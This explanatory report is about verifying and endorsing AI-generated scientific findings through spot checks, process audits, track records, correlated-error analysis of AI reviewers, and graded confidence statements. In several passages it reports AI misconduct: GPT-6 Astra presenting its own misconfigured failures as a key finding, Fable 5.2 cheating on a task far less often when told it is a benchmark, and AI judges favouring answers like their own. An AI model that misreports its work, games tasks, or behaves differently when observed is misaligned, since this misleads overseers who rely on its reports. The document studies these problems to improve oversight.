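People must also agree on what they are checking. In 2023 a group at Berkeley reported that its robotic laboratory, A-Lab, had made 41 of 58 targeted new materials in 17 days. Robots mixed and heated the ingredients, and software judged from X-ray patterns whether each attempt had worked.

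Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, re-examined the published X-ray patterns and concluded that none of the materials was new. They found faults in the analysis of 35 of the 36 compounds that A-Lab had classed as full successes, and some had more than one:

- In 24 cases, A-Lab had predicted a compound in which each element has its own place in the crystal. There was no evidence of this arrangement, and chemists already knew a version in which some elements share places at random.
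- In 18 cases, the predicted X-ray pattern fitted the measured one very poorly.
- In eight cases, the group had compared the measurements with a different structure from the one it had predicted.
- In three cases, A-Lab had identified the compound correctly, but somebody had already reported it.

Five of the supposedly new compounds were relatives of Naples yellow, a pigment of which the ancient Egyptians used variants.

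The Berkeley group then reanalysed the patterns by hand. In *Author Correction*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues confirmed 36 of 40 reported successes and called the other four inconclusive. They explained that "new" had meant new to the prediction platform, "not necessarily new to science". In *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions*, Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues (2026) point out that the correction also counts partly disordered versions of a target as successes. The two sides were therefore partly checking different claims. A body signing for "36 successes" would have to say whether it meant that A-Lab had made roughly what it set out to make, or that nobody had made these materials before.

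Di Gianluca and colleagues tried to make 34 compounds that computer databases listed as stable or nearly so. Four formed ordered structures that nobody had reported. Three others were already known, but the researchers learned this only after searching the literature more thoroughly. This suggests that a database search alone is not enough to check whether a material is new.

The A-Lab case also shows that checking a single analysis can expose a widespread fault. If 35 of 36 analyses are faulty, an expert who examines one at random has a 97% chance of picking a faulty one. The expert has to be independent of the system, though, since A-Lab's own software had already checked every sample.

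### What an average hides

A check can also give a misleading impression because it mixes easy claims with hard ones. Kosmos, an AI system from the company Edison Scientific, analyses data, reads papers and writes reports. Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025), in *Kosmos*, had scientists check 102 statements from its reports, without showing them the code or papers that Kosmos had used as support. The scientists judged 79.4% of the statements to be accurate, but the rate depended on the type of statement:

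| Type of statement | Accurate |
|---|---|
| Data analysis | 85.5% |
| Claims from the literature | 82.1% |
| Synthesis, or interpretation of the two together | 57.9% |

In the dementia study, "patients on this drug developed dementia 15% less often" would be a data statement, and "the drug protects the brain" would be a synthesis. Readers mostly care about syntheses, and Kosmos got only slightly more than half of them right. The overall average is higher because only 19 of the 102 statements were syntheses, while 55 were data statements and 28 came from the literature. With so few syntheses, the true rate for them could be anywhere from about a third to four-fifths.

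The sample has other weaknesses. Mitchener and colleagues, most of whom work for Edison or its partners, took the statements from three reports they considered representative rather than choosing reports at random. When a checker answered "unsure" because a statement was unclear or incomplete, the team clarified it and asked again, so the figures may describe slightly better statements than the ones Kosmos wrote. A medical society that wanted to rely on such a system should draw its own sample and include enough syntheses to judge them separately.

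### Signing after a clean sample

If a society has checked 30 of the 372 results and found no errors, it can sign for each of those 30 individually. If it also has good reason to think that its referees catch nearly every error, it can sign for the claim that probably no more than 33 results in the batch are wrong. It can't sign for any of the other 342 results as verified.

If the claim about the batch is true, a reader who picks one of the 342 results at random has at most about a 10% chance of getting a wrong one. But readers pick the surprising results, such as a much faster algorithm, and these may be surprising because they are wrong. Suppose 20 of the 342 are wrong, and ten of those are among the 40 results that attract the most attention. The claim about the batch would still be true, but a quarter of the results people used would be wrong. The society could reduce this risk by putting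 the results people are most likely to use in the group it checks completely.

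## How do the three grounds compare, and what do they add up to together?

A society that has checked 30 of 372 results can also look at how often the system was right in the past and audit how it produced the other 342. Each of these grounds misses some errors, so a society will usually want more than one.

| | Track record | Process audit | Spot check |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it measures | How often the system's earlier answers were right | Whether the system produced this finding in a sound way | Whether a sample of findings, or of parts of one finding, is correct |
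| Access needed | All past answers, including failures, and the true answers | Logs, data, code and the model itself | The final text of the findings |
| Skill needed | Enough to judge whether new questions resemble old ones | Knowledge of the methods and some knowledge of the subject | Full expertise in the subject |
| Cost | Low if events supply the answers, as with weather; otherwise years of waiting | Specialists' time for every finding | High for each item checked, nothing for the rest |
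| Errors that escape | Mistakes on unfamiliar questions | Misleading data, and faults that leave no trace | Anything outside the sample, and anything the checkers overlook |
| How a producer could exploit it | Choose easy questions or hide failures | Delete failed attempts or tidy the logs | Predict the sample and correct only that part |

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an error that an audit is best placed to catch. GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other AI models but set the limit on their output too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. Recounting the failed runs would also give 22%, and a good record on earlier experiments would not reveal a bad setting in this one. An auditor who read the settings would probably notice that the limit was too low.

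A track record can make a system look better than it is, even if its producer is honest. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gave Anthropic's model a task that offered an easy way to cheat. It cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying the task was part of a benchmark. The line made little difference to how often the previous version, Fable 5.1, cheated. This was a quick experiment, and peralice calls the results very tentative.

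### Combining the evidence

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which a passed check should raise a body's confidence. It is easiest to use with odds, meaning the chance that a finding is right divided by the chance that it is wrong:

$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{P(\text{pass} \mid \text{right})}{P(\text{pass} \mid \text{wrong})}$$

Suppose a company asks a society to sign for a proof, and its AI system has been right about 90% of similar problems. The odds are 9 to 1. The society then audits the process, using an audit that 95% of correct findings and 40% of wrong ones pass. If the proof passes, the odds become

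$$9 \times \frac{0.95}{0.40} \approx 21.4,$$

which is a 95.5% chance that the proof is right.

Next, referees pick three of the proof's ten lemmas at random and verify them fully. If a wrong proof has one false lemma, and the referees catch every error in the lemmas they check, then every correct proof and 70% of wrong ones will pass. Passing multiplies the odds that the proof is correct by 1/0.7, to about 30.5 to 1, and raises the society's confidence to 96.8%.

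In the same calculation with 1,000 proofs, 900 are correct and 100 are wrong. The audit passes 855 of the correct ones and 40 of the wrong ones. The spot check then removes 12 of those 40, so the society signs for 883 proofs, 28 of them wrong.

The starting figure must not already reflect the audit's effect. If the company had published only answers that passed a similar audit, and 90% of those were right, passing another audit would add little to that 90%.

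### When checks miss the same errors

The 96.8% assumes that the audit and the spot check are independent. The spot check catches 30 of the 100 wrong proofs, but it raises the society's confidence only by catching proofs that passed the audit. If all 30 had already failed the audit, the spot check adds nothing, and confidence stays at 95.5%. If all 30 had passed it, only ten wrong proofs remain, and confidence rises to 98.8%.

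The two checks are likely to overlap when both mainly catch careless work. If a system skips part of an argument, there may be signs of this in its logs and an obvious gap in the proof, so auditors and referees both notice. Both may miss a misquoted theorem from an earlier paper, because the logs may look normal and the referees may take the quotation on trust.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for two AI checkers that applies to any pair of checks. If the checks pass shares *p*₁ and *p*₂ of wrong findings, and *ρ* is the correlation between their mistakes, the share that passes both is

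$$p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}.$$

If two independent checks pass 40% and 70% of wrong findings, 28% of wrong findings get through both. A correlation of 0.25 between the checks raises this to about 34% and lowers the society's confidence to 96.2%. At a correlation of about 0.53, the spot check catches no wrong findings that the other check misses.

Dependence between checks matters more when the checks are good. Suppose one check passes 10% of wrong findings and another passes 5%. Together they pass 0.5% if they are independent, but 5% if the first also passes every wrong finding that the second passes. A society that wrongly assumed independence could therefore be signing for ten times as many wrong findings as it thought.

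A body can measure the overlap by running both checks on 100 findings with known errors and counting how many of the errors the auditors missed were caught by the referees. This count matters more than the total number of errors the referees catch.

### Are several AI reviewers several opinions?

AI systems are quick and cheap, so bodies will be tempted to use several of them as auditors or referees. Idrissi usually asks two or three other models what is wrong with a promising argument. He finds their objections useful but does not treat their agreement as independent confirmation.

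Measurements support his caution. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models had more mistakes in common, even when different companies had built them.

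A panel of AI reviewers may therefore contain far fewer opinions than members. If *k* reviewers' errors have an average correlation of *φ*, the panel is worth roughly

$$\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\varphi}$$

independent reviewers. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models to say whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it, or did neither. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine were worth about 2.2 independent judges. When they agreed unanimously they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas independent judges would have been wrong about 0.02% of the time. On the same task, ten people were worth nearly six independent judges.

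Kohli counted an answer as wrong if it differed from the majority view of 100 people, so some of these errors may be defensible readings of ambiguous sentences. But the panel was worth only 2.7 judges even on sentences where at least 80% of the people agreed.

Choosing models from different companies gives only limited protection against shared errors. In each of the three pairs with the most similar errors in Kohli's panel, the two models came from different companies. Gorbett and colleagues had pairs of models judge whether statements were true, and read the models' verdicts from their internal activity. Pairing models from different families reduced the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false statements that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and it rose slightly when the verdicts were read another way. This is partly because two inaccurate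 models will often accept the same false statement by chance.

Comparing models in pairs can also understate the risk that a whole panel fails. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models on 330 mathematics problems. All 67 failed on 17 of them, so no vote among the models could have got those problems right. The pairwise correlations had predicted that all the models would fail together on only about two-fifths as many problems.

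Most of these tests used short questions, and many of the models are now out of date, so a society cannot infer from the results what the correlation would be between two current models reviewing a long proof. The results do show that the society should measure this correlation instead of assuming it is zero.

### Do AI reviewers favour their own work?

AI reviewers may also overrate answers like their own. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, had a large Qwen model mark other models' answers. It marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct, but only 67% of a Llama model's, even though the Llama model was more accurate. All nine reviewers they tested gave higher marks to models that made similar mistakes to their own, even after the researchers adjusted for differences in accuracy.

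Clear marking criteria do not stop models from favouring their own work. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) asked models to judge whether code would pass certain tests, which the researchers could check by running the code. When the code failed, GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to say it had passed if GPT-5 had written it. About 97% of GPT-5's verdicts were correct overall, so the mistake was rare even though the bias was large. In a separate test on following instructions, a panel of five models was less biased than its members but still showed some bias.

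A model's apparent preference for its own answers may reflect uncertainty rather than vanity. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, point out that a model that got a question wrong may be a poor judge of any answer to it. They repeated four earlier studies, replacing the reviewer's own wrong answer with another model's wrong answer, and reviewers often favoured that one too. The researchers attribute about 90% of the measured self-preference to the reviewers' uncertainty, and about half of the earlier results were no longer statistically significant.

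This is only partly reassuring. A society could solve the problem by using a different model if reviewers simply favoured their own work, but if they fail because some questions are hard for them, another model that finds the same questions hard will fail too.

Evidence from real peer review is similar. *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (Sharma, Joachims and Dean, 2026) examined more than 125,000 paper-review pairs from AI conferences. Reviewers who used AI were more lenient towards weak papers in general, and AI-assisted papers were more often weak, which made these reviewers seem especially kind to papers written with AI. Reviews written entirely by AI gave good and bad papers much the same scores, so a good score from one adds almost no evidence that a paper is good.

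A society can still use AI reviewers to look for errors, because people can check a specific objection. If it wants to count the reviewers' approval as evidence, it should first test them on mistakes the system under review has made, since planted ones may be easier to spot.

### Matching the checks to the finding

The best combination depends on the finding. Suppose a developer asks a medical charity to endorse 50 AI predictions, each naming a protein that drugs could block to slow a disease. The charity should spend most of its money on spot checks, by having a laboratory block ten of the proteins, chosen at random, in diseased cells. It should also audit the process to learn whether the system found new links or only repeated ones from published papers. The track record will provide little evidence for years because drug trials are slow.

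Even if all ten tests succeed, up to 11 of the 50 predictions could be wrong about the cells, at 95% confidence. The tests also don't show whether blocking any of these proteins would help patients, who may respond differently from cells in a dish.

A process audit gives the society little direct evidence that a 300-page proof in ordinary English is valid, since validity doesn't depend on how the system found the proof. But the logs may show which lemmas the system struggled with, and referees could start with those. They should also check every lemma that the rest of the proof relies on heavily, and use AI reviewers to look for objections. The system's track record can help the society decide whether the proof deserves this much effort.

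There could still be one false step in a part that nobody checked. If the proof has 100 lemmas and the referees verify a random 20, the society's confidence in the proof rises only from 90% to about 92%. The society might do better to spend the money on translating the proof into Lean.

Suppose a finance ministry wants an association of economists to endorse an AI forecast that inflation will be 4% in two years. The economists can check the input data and the arithmetic, but nobody can spot-check the 4% itself, so they have to rely mainly on the system's track record. That record is shorter than it looks, because ten years of quarterly forecasts provide 40 results but only five non-overlapping two-year periods. Testing the system on earlier decades may not help, because its training data probably included what happened next.

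An audit could establish whether the ministry ran the system 20 times and chose the forecast it liked. Asking other AI models for forecasts would add little. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared three models on 568 forecasting questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. By the formula Kohli used, the three models are equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters, while three people whose errors had a correlation of 0.2 would be equivalent to about 2.1. None of these checks covers a shock unlike anything in the record, such as a war that doubles energy prices.

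### Who pays, and who can refuse?

It seems fair for the producer to pay for the checks, since it benefits from the signature. The danger is that it will also choose the checkers. In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. Reporting on a two-year field experiment, *Truth-telling by Third Party Auditors and The Response of Polluting Firms* found that these auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit, when actual emissions were typically higher.

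According to 3ie, a non-profit that funds evaluations of development programmes, the researchers tried a different system at 233 of the 473 plants in the trial, where auditors were assigned at random. The auditors received a fixed fee from a central pool, and independent agencies repeated some of their measurements. In the second year, the auditors also earned a bonus for accuracy. Their reports became more truthful, but the trial changed too many things at once to show which change mattered most.

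AI developers could pay into a similar pool, and an independent office could assign the checkers. Repeating the measurements would be harder, because an agency can measure a chimney's emissions again but can't check a forecast for 2028 the same way. The office could instead pay checkers a bonus for each planted error they catch.

Fees can make a signature less reliable without any visible change to it. Suppose the society's auditors fear losing a client, so they pass half of the findings they would otherwise fail. The audit now passes 97.5% of correct findings and 70% of wrong ones, so a pass raises the society's confidence from 90% to 92.6% instead of 95.5%. Out of 1,000 findings, 70 wrong ones get through instead of 40.

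A producer can also take a rejected finding to another body. If three honest bodies each pass 40% of wrong findings independently, a wrong finding has a 78% chance of passing at least one. Readers see the signature but not the refusals. Bodies could prevent this by entering each finding in a shared public register before they begin to check it.

Deadlines do the most harm when signing is the default. If a society will sign on Friday unless somebody objects, it treats an unfinished check as a passed one. It should instead leave a finding unsigned until the checkers have finished. The checkers should be able to stop a signature, and the people who negotiate the fees should not be able to overrule them. The fee should be the same whether the society signs or refuses.

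Besides money, the wish to be first can create pressure to sign. A mathematical society, for example, may want its name on a famous theorem before anyone else's. But if a body is penalized only for signing wrong findings, its safest policy is to refuse everything. The audit in the example already rejects 45 of 900 correct findings, so a bonus for accuracy should also take account of the correct findings that checkers reject.

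## How should partial confidence be stated?

A body that has finished its checks can give a graded endorsement instead of simply signing or refusing. This is a signed statement of how confident it is, on what grounds, and about which part of the finding. The society that audited a proof and verified three of its ten lemmas ended up about 96% confident. Many readers would take an unqualified signature to mean that the proof is certain, while a refusal would deprive them of a proof that is probably right. Several professions already have scales for such cases, although their grades measure different things.

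### Wrong, or just unchecked?

Auditors can give four kinds of opinion on a company's accounts. An unqualified opinion, often called "clean", means that the accounts are fair in all important respects. The choice among the other three depends on what the problem is and how far it spreads:

| | The problem is confined to part of the accounts | The problem affects the accounts as a whole |
|---|---|---|
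| The accounts are wrong | Qualified: fair except for this item | Adverse: not fair |
| The auditor could not get enough evidence | Qualified: fair except for what this item might hide | Disclaimer: no opinion |

Suppose the bridge company's auditor cannot find enough evidence that the cables will last 40 years. If the cables are a modest part of what the company owns, the auditor can give a qualified opinion that names them. If the company owns little else, the auditor may have to disclaim an opinion. An adverse opinion would require evidence that the 40-year figure is wrong. Bodies that assess AI findings also need to distinguish a lack of evidence from evidence of error. Otherwise, readers who see "not endorsed" cannot tell whether referees found an error or never looked.

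Auditors also change their wording to match how much work they did. A full audit gives *reasonable assurance*, which is high but not absolute, and the auditor states a positive opinion. A lighter review gives *limited assurance*. The reviewer mostly questions managers and looks for figures that don't fit, then reports that nothing has come to light to suggest the accounts are wrong. A reviewer who had barely looked could truthfully report the same thing, so readers can conclude little from it without a description of the work.

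### Confidence and likelihood

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) uses two scales, which Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010), in *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*, set out. *Confidence* has five levels, from very low to very high. Authors choose one by judging whether the evidence is limited, medium or robust, and whether agreement is low, medium or high. The levels are not probabilities. *Likelihood* is a probability, and each term has a range:

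| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

The geological survey's estimate shows why two scales are useful. A 2% chance of very strong shaking is "very unlikely" on the likelihood scale, but the survey could have low confidence in the 2% because its evidence comes from a single opaque model. Under the guidance, authors should generally state likelihoods only when confidence is high or very high, and should not write "about as likely as not" when they mean that they don't know.

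The likelihood terms overlap, so "likely" does not rule out 99%. Mastrandrea and colleagues prefer a numerical range, such as 90–95%, when authors have enough information to give one. They also ask authors for a "traceable account" of the evidence behind each finding. That is good advice for any signatory, because critics need such an account to dispute the reasoning behind a grade.

### Grades with reasons

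Many medical guidelines use GRADE, a system that rates the certainty of evidence as high, moderate, low or very low. The rating applies to one outcome at a time, so the evidence that a drug prevents strokes can be high while the evidence that it prevents dementia is low. Randomised trials start at high. Observational studies, in which researchers only record what happened to patients, start at low. BMJ Best Practice's *What is GRADE?* lists five reasons for lowering a rating:

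- *risk of bias*, when the studies had flaws that could push the result one way;
- *imprecision*, when there were too few patients to pin the effect down;
- *inconsistency*, when different studies disagree;
- *indirectness*, when the studies covered different patients or outcomes from the ones that matter;
- *publication bias*, when unfavourable results may have gone unpublished.

Each can lower a rating by one or two levels, according to *Assessing certainty of evidence* from Australia's health research council, the NHMRC. Less often, assessors raise a rating, for example because the effect is very large or increases with the dose.

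The AI agent's dementia study is observational, so its rating would start at low. If doctors tended to give the drug to healthier patients, the risk of bias would reduce the rating to very low, and a 15% difference is too small to raise it again.

GRADE's most useful feature for a signatory is that it gives a named reason for each level by which it lowers a certainty rating. A doctor who thinks the bias was harmless can restore the level lost for it and see what the evidence would then support. The Kepler referees, who were "99% certain", could not give readers a similar breakdown of their doubt.

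### A score for every part of a prediction

Some AI systems score their own output. AlphaFold gives every amino acid in a predicted protein a score from 0 to 100, which estimates how well the distances between atoms in that part of the protein would match an experimental structure. *Fold or flop* gives the usual bands: 90 or more is very high confidence, 70 to 90 is high, 50 to 70 is low, and below 50 is very low.

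Readers can use these confidence scores because researchers have compared them with measurements. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome* reports a test on 10,215 protein chains, containing about 2.76 million amino acids, that the developers had held out of training. The scores were well calibrated, meaning they agreed with the measured accuracy.

The scores are still easy to misread. A score of 90 is a predicted mark out of 100 for the accuracy of the local shape only, not a 90% chance of being right. As *AlphaFold Protein Structure Database* explains, a protein may have several compact sections that AlphaFold predicts well while getting their positions relative to one another wrong. A chemist could see high scores all along such a protein and still design a drug for a nonexistent gap between two sections. A body that passes on a machine's scores should explain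 what they measure.

### How much may a prediction count?

Medical geneticists have gone further by setting how much a machine's prediction can contribute to a decision. Many patients carry a rare variant that changes one amino acid in a protein, and a laboratory has to decide whether it causes disease. The laboratory combines several kinds of evidence, such as whether relatives with the variant are also ill. In the probability version of the rules, it calls a variant "likely pathogenic" when the probability that it causes disease reaches 90%, and "pathogenic" at 99%.

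Rules from 2015 let computer predictions count only as "supporting" evidence, the weakest grade, and only if several programs agreed. This was crude because many of the programs overlap and so are not independent.

Pejaver, Byrne and colleagues (2022), in *Calibration of computational tools for missense variant pathogenicity classification*, replaced the rule with measurements, working with the Clinical Genome Resource (ClinGen), which sets standards for such decisions. They tested 13 programs on 11,834 variants that laboratories had already classified, after removing those they knew the programs had seen in training. For each range of a program's scores, they worked out how much a score in that range should raise the odds that a variant is harmful. They estimated that 4.41% of rare variants in the relevant genes are harmful, which gives these grades:

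| Strength of evidence | Multiplies the odds by | Raises the probability from 4.41% to |
|---|---|---|
| Supporting | 2.4 | 10% |
| Moderate | 5.8 | 21% |
| Strong | 34 | 61% |
| Very strong | 1,124 | 98% |

Several programs' highest scores counted as strong evidence that a variant is harmful, but none counted as very strong. A prediction alone can therefore take a variant to about 61%, well short of 90%. In a later version with points, which *Gene- and domain-aware calibration increases the clinical utility of variant effect predictors* uses, supporting evidence is worth one point, moderate two and strong four. Each point multiplies the odds by about 2.4, so it takes six to reach 90%:

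$$\frac{0.0441}{0.9559}\times 2.406^{6}\approx 8.9 \text{ to } 1, \text{ or about } 90\%.$$

The laboratory has to get the last two points from other evidence. *Assessment of the evidence yield for the calibrated PP3/BP4 computational recommendations* found a median of one strong prediction per person among 300 people with rare diseases, so a laboratory that treated each one as a diagnosis would make many mistakes.

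The new grades have had a modest effect. Dubé, Kim and colleagues applied them to variants that a Toronto hospital had reported as uncertain (*Reclassification of missense variant pathogenicity using ClinGen recommendations*, 2026). A median of 5% moved to another class, and none moved all the way to pathogenic.

Other organizations could copy this approach. The medical charity, for example, could decide in advance that an AI prediction may justify paying for a laboratory test but never, by itself, for a clinical trial. But it would need many past predictions with known outcomes to set the limit as precisely as ClinGen did.

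### "A high chance of being correct"

In February 2026, OpenAI posted attempts at all ten First Proof problems, which became a test of graded statements about AI mathematics. Howlett (2026) quotes the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as saying that six of them "have a high chance of being correct" (*First Proof is AI's toughest math test yet. The results are mixed*). Mathematicians had already pointed to possible holes in at least one.

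Six days later OpenAI repeated the claim for its attempts at problems 4, 5, 6, 9 and 10. It had also thought its attempt at problem 2 was likely correct, but came to believe it was wrong after reading the organisers' commentary and other people's analysis. In mid-March, Howlett (2026) reported in *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* that five of OpenAI's proofs appeared to be correct.

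Five out of six is a respectable result for a "high chance". OpenAI named the problems, so people could check the claim, and it publicly admitted its mistake. But it never gave a number, so if reviewers had found only four correct proofs, OpenAI could have said it had meant four out of six.

Google published its experts' votes instead. *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously* (Feng, Jung and colleagues, 2026) reports that the company's system returned no answer to four problems. The experts unanimously accepted its best answers to five others, but only five of seven experts accepted its best answer to problem 8. None of the seven thought the argument contained an error, but most thought parts of it were sketchy. They disagreed about whether a proof with such gaps met Google's definition of "correct", which was that a journal could publish it after minor revisions. The vote therefore does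 not mean that the proof has a 71% chance of being right.

*First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) lists the four grades the organisers defined for the second round in June: essentially flawless, minor revisions (a few errors that are easy to correct), major revisions (a flaw that takes significant work to fix) and rejected. The first two counted as a pass. Even so, *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* (Howlett, 2026) reports that some proofs were so close to the pass mark that the best system got "six or seven" out of ten. Defining the grades reduces disagreement between graders but doesn't remove it, so a grading body should publish any split vote along with the grade.

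### Scoring the signatory

If a body gives its confidence as a number, other people can later measure how good its judgement was. The usual measure is the Brier score. Let *p* be the stated probability that a finding is right, and let *o* be 1 if it proves right and 0 if it proves wrong. Over *n* findings,

$$B=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i-o_i)^2.$$

A perfect score is 0, and always saying 50% scores 0.25. If OpenAI's "high chance" meant 90%, its score on the six attempts is (5 × 0.01 + 0.81)/6, or about 0.14.

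Calibration is not the only thing that affects the score. Suppose three societies each sign the same 100 findings, of which 90 are right:

| | Stated confidence | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Society A | 90% for all 100 | 0.090 |
| Society B | 97.5% for 80 findings, of which 78 are right; 60% for the other 20, of which 12 are right | 0.068 |
| Society C | 99% for all 100 | 0.098 |

Society C is overconfident. A and B are both perfectly calibrated, but B scores better because it tells readers which 20 findings to be careful with.

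A signatory cannot expect to improve its score by exaggerating or hedging. If it thinks a finding has a 70% chance of being right and says so, its expected score is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7², or 0.21. That would worsen to 0.27 if it said 95% and to 0.25 if it said 50%.

Scoring a body's stated confidence requires many known outcomes. A body with a 95% chance of being right on each finding would still have about a one-in-four chance of making at least one mistake in six, so OpenAI's six attempts are weak evidence about its calibration. A mathematical society can get outcomes sooner by having referees fully check a random sample of the findings it has signed. The geological survey may have to wait decades, which is a reason for it to describe its confidence in words and explain why it cannot be more precise.

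### Nineteen errors in 372

Even well-calibrated statements can mislead when there are many of them. If a society signs each of the 372 results in OpenAI's October release at 95%, it should expect

$$372 \times 0.05 = 18.6$$

of them to be wrong, or about 19. If the errors are independent, the number will probably be between 11 and 27, and the chance of no errors at all is less than one in 100 million. If several results depend on the same lemma, 19 is still the expected number, but the true number could be much further from it.

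A 95% confidence in each result is reassuring to a reader who looks up one, but a reader who builds on 20 of them has only a 36% chance that all 20 are right. The society should therefore give both its confidence in each result and the expected number of errors in the batch. OpenAI's announcement did not include either figure.

Stating a separate confidence level for each group of results would help more. About 156 of the results came with Lean proofs. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) pointed out four days after the release that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. Suppose the society's members read those statements and sign the 156 at 99.5% confidence, then sign the other 216 at 92%. The society would still expect about 18 errors, but about 17 of them would be in the group without Lean proofs.

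Leech and colleagues also report that OpenAI claimed full solutions to 63% of the problems and solutions to special cases of another 27%. The society should state how much of a problem a result solves separately from how confident it is in that result, since a proof of a special case can be certain and a claimed full solution can be doubtful.

### What readers hear

In a 2009 experiment by the psychologist David Budescu and colleagues, 223 volunteers read sentences from an IPCC report and gave the probabilities they thought terms such as "very likely" were meant to convey. Their answers were generally too close to 50%, so they took "very likely" to mean something less likely than the IPCC intended, and "very unlikely" to mean something more likely. Letting people consult the IPCC's table of definitions did not solve the problem. Putting the range in the sentence itself, as in "very likely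 (greater than 90%)", worked better.

In 2014 Budescu's group reported a larger study, with 25 samples in 24 countries and 17 languages. They found the same pull towards 50% and the same benefit from adding numbers. Readers were also better at telling the terms apart when they had the numbers.

Suppose a society writes that each of the 372 results is "very likely" correct, meaning 95%, and readers take this to mean 75%. They will expect 93 errors instead of 19 and may ignore good work. The same misreading is more dangerous when the statement is a warning. If an engineer writes that a bridge's cables are "very likely" to fail within ten years, meaning 95%, town officials who read this as 75% may put off a repair they would otherwise have made.

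Mastrandrea and colleagues also note that readers may interpret the same term differently when more is at stake, and that a 10% chance of dying sounds worse than a 90% chance of surviving. They suggest stating both probabilities. A signatory could write that each of the 372 results has a 95% chance of being right and a 5% chance of being wrong, so about 19 are probably wrong.

### Do grades let a body escape blame?

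A critic might say that grades let a body take credit when a finding is right and avoid blame when it is wrong, by pointing out that it only said 95%. "Likely" is even safer for the body, since it covers everything from 66% up.

A long series of confidence statements can be refuted, even if a single one cannot. One error does not refute "95%", and it counts even less against "likely". But if a society has signed 200 unrelated findings at 95% and 40 prove wrong, bad luck is not a believable explanation. To make this test possible, the society has to state its confidence in numbers, publish it before anyone knows the outcomes, and keep every statement on a public list, including those it has withdrawn.

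The list also discourages excessive caution. A society whose findings are right 95% of the time would score about 0.05 if it always stated 95% confidence, and a worse 0.17 if it always stated 60%. The society could still improve its average by signing hundreds of trivial findings, so it should publish separate scores for different subjects and levels of difficulty.

A body that grades its confidence is still answerable for each mistake. Someone who relied on one of the 19 wrong results is entitled to ask why the society gave it 95%, what it had checked, and whether it will correct the record. Saying that it expected 19 errors doesn't answer these questions. A body should also set a minimum, perhaps 90%, below which it may publish an assessment but not call it an endorsement.

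### A model statement

A graded endorsement needs at least five parts: the exact claim, the grounds, what people did and did not check, the confidence, and the conditions for withdrawal. For the proof with ten lemmas, it might read like this:

| Part | Wording |
|---|---|
| Claim | The society endorses Theorem 1 as it appears in version 3 of the manuscript, whose fingerprint is on our register. We do not endorse the introduction's claims about who proved what first, or about applications. |
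| Grounds | The AI system has been right on about 90% of similar problems. Our auditors examined its logs and found no fault. In our tests, this audit also passed 40% of wrong proofs. |
| Checked | Two referees fully verified Lemmas 2, 5 and 9. We drew these at random after the authors had fixed the text. |
| Not checked | Nobody has fully verified the other seven lemmas, or the three earlier theorems that the proof cites. There is no machine-checked proof. |
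| Confidence | We think there is about a 96% chance that the proof is correct and a 4% chance that it is not. Of every 100 proofs we endorse at this level, we expect about four to be wrong. |
| Withdrawal | We will suspend this endorsement if we receive a specific objection that we cannot answer within 14 days. We will withdraw it if anyone confirms an error that the authors cannot repair without changing Theorem 1. A new version needs a new endorsement. |

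*A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026), which assesses the reviews of OpenAI's ten August results, distinguishes between the statement in Lean, the theorem in the manuscript, and the achievement the company advertises. The wording of the claim follows this distinction. A review may support the theorem but leave open whether the company achieved what it advertises.

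A body will be most tempted to leave out the "not checked" row. Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish a confirmed error, a gap that nobody has filled, a missing step that readers can supply, and a check that did not go deep enough to support a verdict. Two reviewers of the August paper's eighth chapter found no error, but one asked for minor revisions and the other for major ones, because some steps were too compressed to verify. Sienicki and Sienicki recorded this as incomplete verification and did not average the two recommendations. AGMAI similarly wants a laboratory to state how far it has formalised a paper, for example that the Lean proof is complete apart from certain standard results.

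The society suspends its endorsement before withdrawing it because objections can be wrong too. In an early audit of the sixth chapter, the auditors thought they had found an error in a formula and a counterexample to it. But the software that extracted the text from a PDF had dropped a bar over one symbol, turning the probability of failure into the probability of success. The auditors withdrew the objection after looking at the original page.

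For a batch, the society should also state the number of findings, how many it expects to be wrong, and any lemmas or data that many of the findings share. If an error turns up in a shared lemma, readers will know which other endorsements to stop relying on while the society investigates.
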